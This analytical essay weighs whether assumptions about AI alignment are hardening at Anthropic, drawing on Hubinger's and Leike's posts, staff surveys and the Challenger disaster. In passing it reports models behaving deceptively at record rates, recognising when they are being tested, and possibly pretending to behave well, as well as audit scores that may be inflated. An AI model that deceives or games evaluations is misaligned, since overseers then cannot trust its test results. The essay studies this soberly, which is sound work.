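Anthropic's models had reached the top of its automated tests, so its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None of the 16 thought so. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, since the sample was small, the question was coarse and people answer such questions badly. Even if one in ten of all the staff had thought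 it could, a random sample of 16 would have had a 19% chance of including none of them.

Answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. According to *wunan's shortform*, heavy users in one system card reported a median doubling of their productivity and a mean above three times, though wunan suspected that these figures were inflated. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, mentions a poll that asked a more demanding question. Around the end of 2025, managers in alignment research said that they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. A manager who would give up a quarter of a team must think that the tools make the rest at least a third more productive, which is well short of double. The figures come from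 different people and dates, so they don't contradict one another, but they are a poor guide to how well staff judge their own situation.

The best evidence on alignment comes from two long posts by senior researchers at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) began as an internal document. Hubinger, who leads work on stress-testing alignment, thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but he sees little evidence against the possibility that aligning much stronger ones will be as hard as the Apollo programme. Researchers can still read what today's models do and spot most of their misbehaviour, and the hard version of the problem begins when they no longer can.

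Hubinger also revisited three predictions he had made at the start of 2024. He had given a 5–10% chance that training a model to predict text would alone produce catastrophic misalignment, and he lowered this to 1–5% after models grew much larger without it happening. He had given 20–25% to his biggest worry, training systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods. He still considers this the most serious danger because developers had not yet done enough of that training to test the prediction. He changed his mind only where there was new evidence, as someone who is learning should.

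Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) is more hopeful. In early 2025, Leike was nervous enough about deceptive behaviour in new models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Over the following months, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. Simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour.

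Some of his evidence comes from a result that could have contradicted him. The team found that one set of training data made a model more likely to notice when it was being tested, and removed that data. If earlier good scores had come mainly from models recognizing the tests, the new model should have behaved worse. It did recognize tests less often, but it behaved better. Other parts of the training changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the data, and OpenAI's researchers later found that models scored better when they knew what a test was for. Still, the result is stronger evidence than a long run of releases without incident.

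Leike called this the most optimistic he had been about alignment, but added that researchers were still working "on easy mode". He hopes people won't have to align a superintelligence directly, and can instead build an AI researcher about as good as themselves, which they can still understand, and let it do the rest. To gain confidence in its results, they could have models replicate the most interesting ones many times. A commenter on the post objected that closely related models will make the same mistakes. In that case, ten replications might provide little more evidence than one, as with the valve test that appeared in five documents.

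### Whether dissent counts against hardening

Hubinger thanked nineteen people for discussing his document, including Leike and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. So people near the top of the company have heard an employee argue that alignment may be very hard. That is more reassuring than if nobody there dared to write it.

Open dissent is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because NASA's files on the booster joint were full of dissent too, and NASA kept flying it. Hubinger and Leike also disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both think that today's models are in fairly good shape and that the hard part hasn't arrived, and both want AI to do much of the remaining research. Hubinger calls that "a very good plan" but warns that somebody has to align the AI doing the research first. If an assumption is hardening at Anthropic, it is more likely to be one they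 both rely on than one they argue about.

Dissent at AI companies also comes from further up than it did at NASA. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Pachocki, at OpenAI, argued for slowdowns the same month. Neither man can have become complacent about the danger the way Shuttle managers did about foam.

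Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and his company's policy no longer commits it to stopping alone. In Cohen's terms, he may believe that the danger is serious while accepting, as a premise for running the company, that the company has to keep going. That premise can also harden into unquestioned belief. It started as a judgement about a situation that had "not yet arisen", and people at the company could easily stop asking whether a particular pause, at a particular time, would help less careful rivals. Appointing more pessimists would not prevent this, since many pessimists share the premise.

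Whether objections ever change what a company does is a better sign of learning than whether people dissent. Leike reports that early versions of one 2025 model were deceptive at record rates, and that the team fixed most of this before release. At Thiokol, engineers objected the night before the Challenger launch, but the launch went ahead.

### Pessimism can harden too

"Alignment is very hard" is also a working assumption, and some people have acted on it for twenty years. Its critics think people still hold it despite evidence that should have weakened it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network and rerun it as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. Others point out that early pessimists expected advanced AI to be a ruthless optimizer of some goal, but the systems companies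 built learned from human writing and behave in many ways like people. They conclude that this prediction failed and that the people who made it should be less confident.

The four signs of hardening apply here in the same way.

1. The hedge disappears. Hubinger's text argues that it is "very possible" that alignment is as hard as Apollo. His title calls it hard, and many more people will repeat the title than read the text.
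2. People forget the conditions. Some of the older arguments concerned systems trained from the start to achieve goals over long periods. Anyone who applies them unchanged to a model trained mostly on text has dropped a condition that Hubinger keeps.
3. Nobody rechecks it. Hubinger returned to his 2024 predictions with numbers. Someone who has held the same view since 2015, and has never named a result that would change it, has not done the equivalent.
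4. People explain contrary results in ways that save the assumption. If a model behaves badly, alignment is hard. If it behaves well, it must be pretending, or too weak for the problem to appear.

The fourth can be a mistake in arithmetic. If a model passes the test 90% of the time when alignment is easy and 40% when it is hard, a failure is 6 to 1 evidence that alignment is hard, and should move an undecided person from 50% to 86%. Anyone who accepts that also has to accept that a pass should move the same person from 50% to 31%. A pessimist can consistently argue that the test is worthless because a deceptive model would pass it as often as an honest one, but only by also giving up the claim that a failure is 6 to 1 evidence.

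Hubinger avoids this mistake. He treats the good behaviour of current models as weak evidence that alignment will stay easy. Because researchers easily caught the models' known misbehaviour, he also refuses to count it as evidence that alignment will be hard. But the critics have a fair point that if systems that learn from human writing are gentler than people once expected, that is some evidence about stronger systems of the same type, though it may stop applying if long-term training in the world changes what the systems are like.

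Bratman's builder loses little by coming to believe the pessimistic figure, but a laboratory could lose more. If its researchers were convinced that only a deep theoretical advance could help, they might neglect the simple changes to training that Leike found so effective. They might also stop noticing which of their warnings had failed to come true, which would give outsiders good reason to discount later warnings.

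### Where the comparison with NASA is weak

NASA's specifications allowed no damage to the seals or the tank, so anyone could compare the latest damage with zero. No one has set a comparable limit on how often a model may deceive its users. The nearest thing to an original standard is what a company first promised. Anthropic makes that comparison possible by keeping its earlier policies online, along with marked-up copies of recent changes. But it issued four versions in the twenty months to May 2025 and at least five more between February and July 2026. A reader who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every small change without noticing how much the latest policy differs from the first.

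Alignment is also harder to measure. An engineer could photograph the damage to an O-ring and measure it with a gauge at 0.053 inches. Leike's best measure of alignment is one AI system's opinion of how another behaved when a third provoked it, and he calls it very imperfect. Researchers also use that measure to decide what to fix, so scores could improve partly because the team has learned what the auditor looks for. Barkett and colleagues think poor measurement makes the worry about drift more serious, since nobody can correct what they can't see. But it also makes drift harder to establish, and the critics and the companies may both be judging from impressions.

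People in AI companies know far more about this danger than NASA's managers did, which probably helps. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to check. Still, NASA's managers could read "catastrophe" as a category on a form, whereas researchers such as Hubinger study the possibility of failure full-time.

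Staff also choose their employers partly by their views, more than rocket engineers did. Suppose 40 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think that alignment is very hard. Twenty of them leave in protest, and only five of their 20 replacements share their view. The proportion falls from 40% to 25%, and the laboratory has become more optimistic without anyone learning anything or changing their mind. The laboratory they join becomes more pessimistic in the same way. Leike's career shows how confusing this can be for an outsider. Barkett and colleagues list his departure from OpenAI in 2024 among the testimony to examine for signs of drift, but less than two years later, at a different company, he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Surveying the same people every year with the same question, including those who had left, could separate changes of mind from changes of staff.
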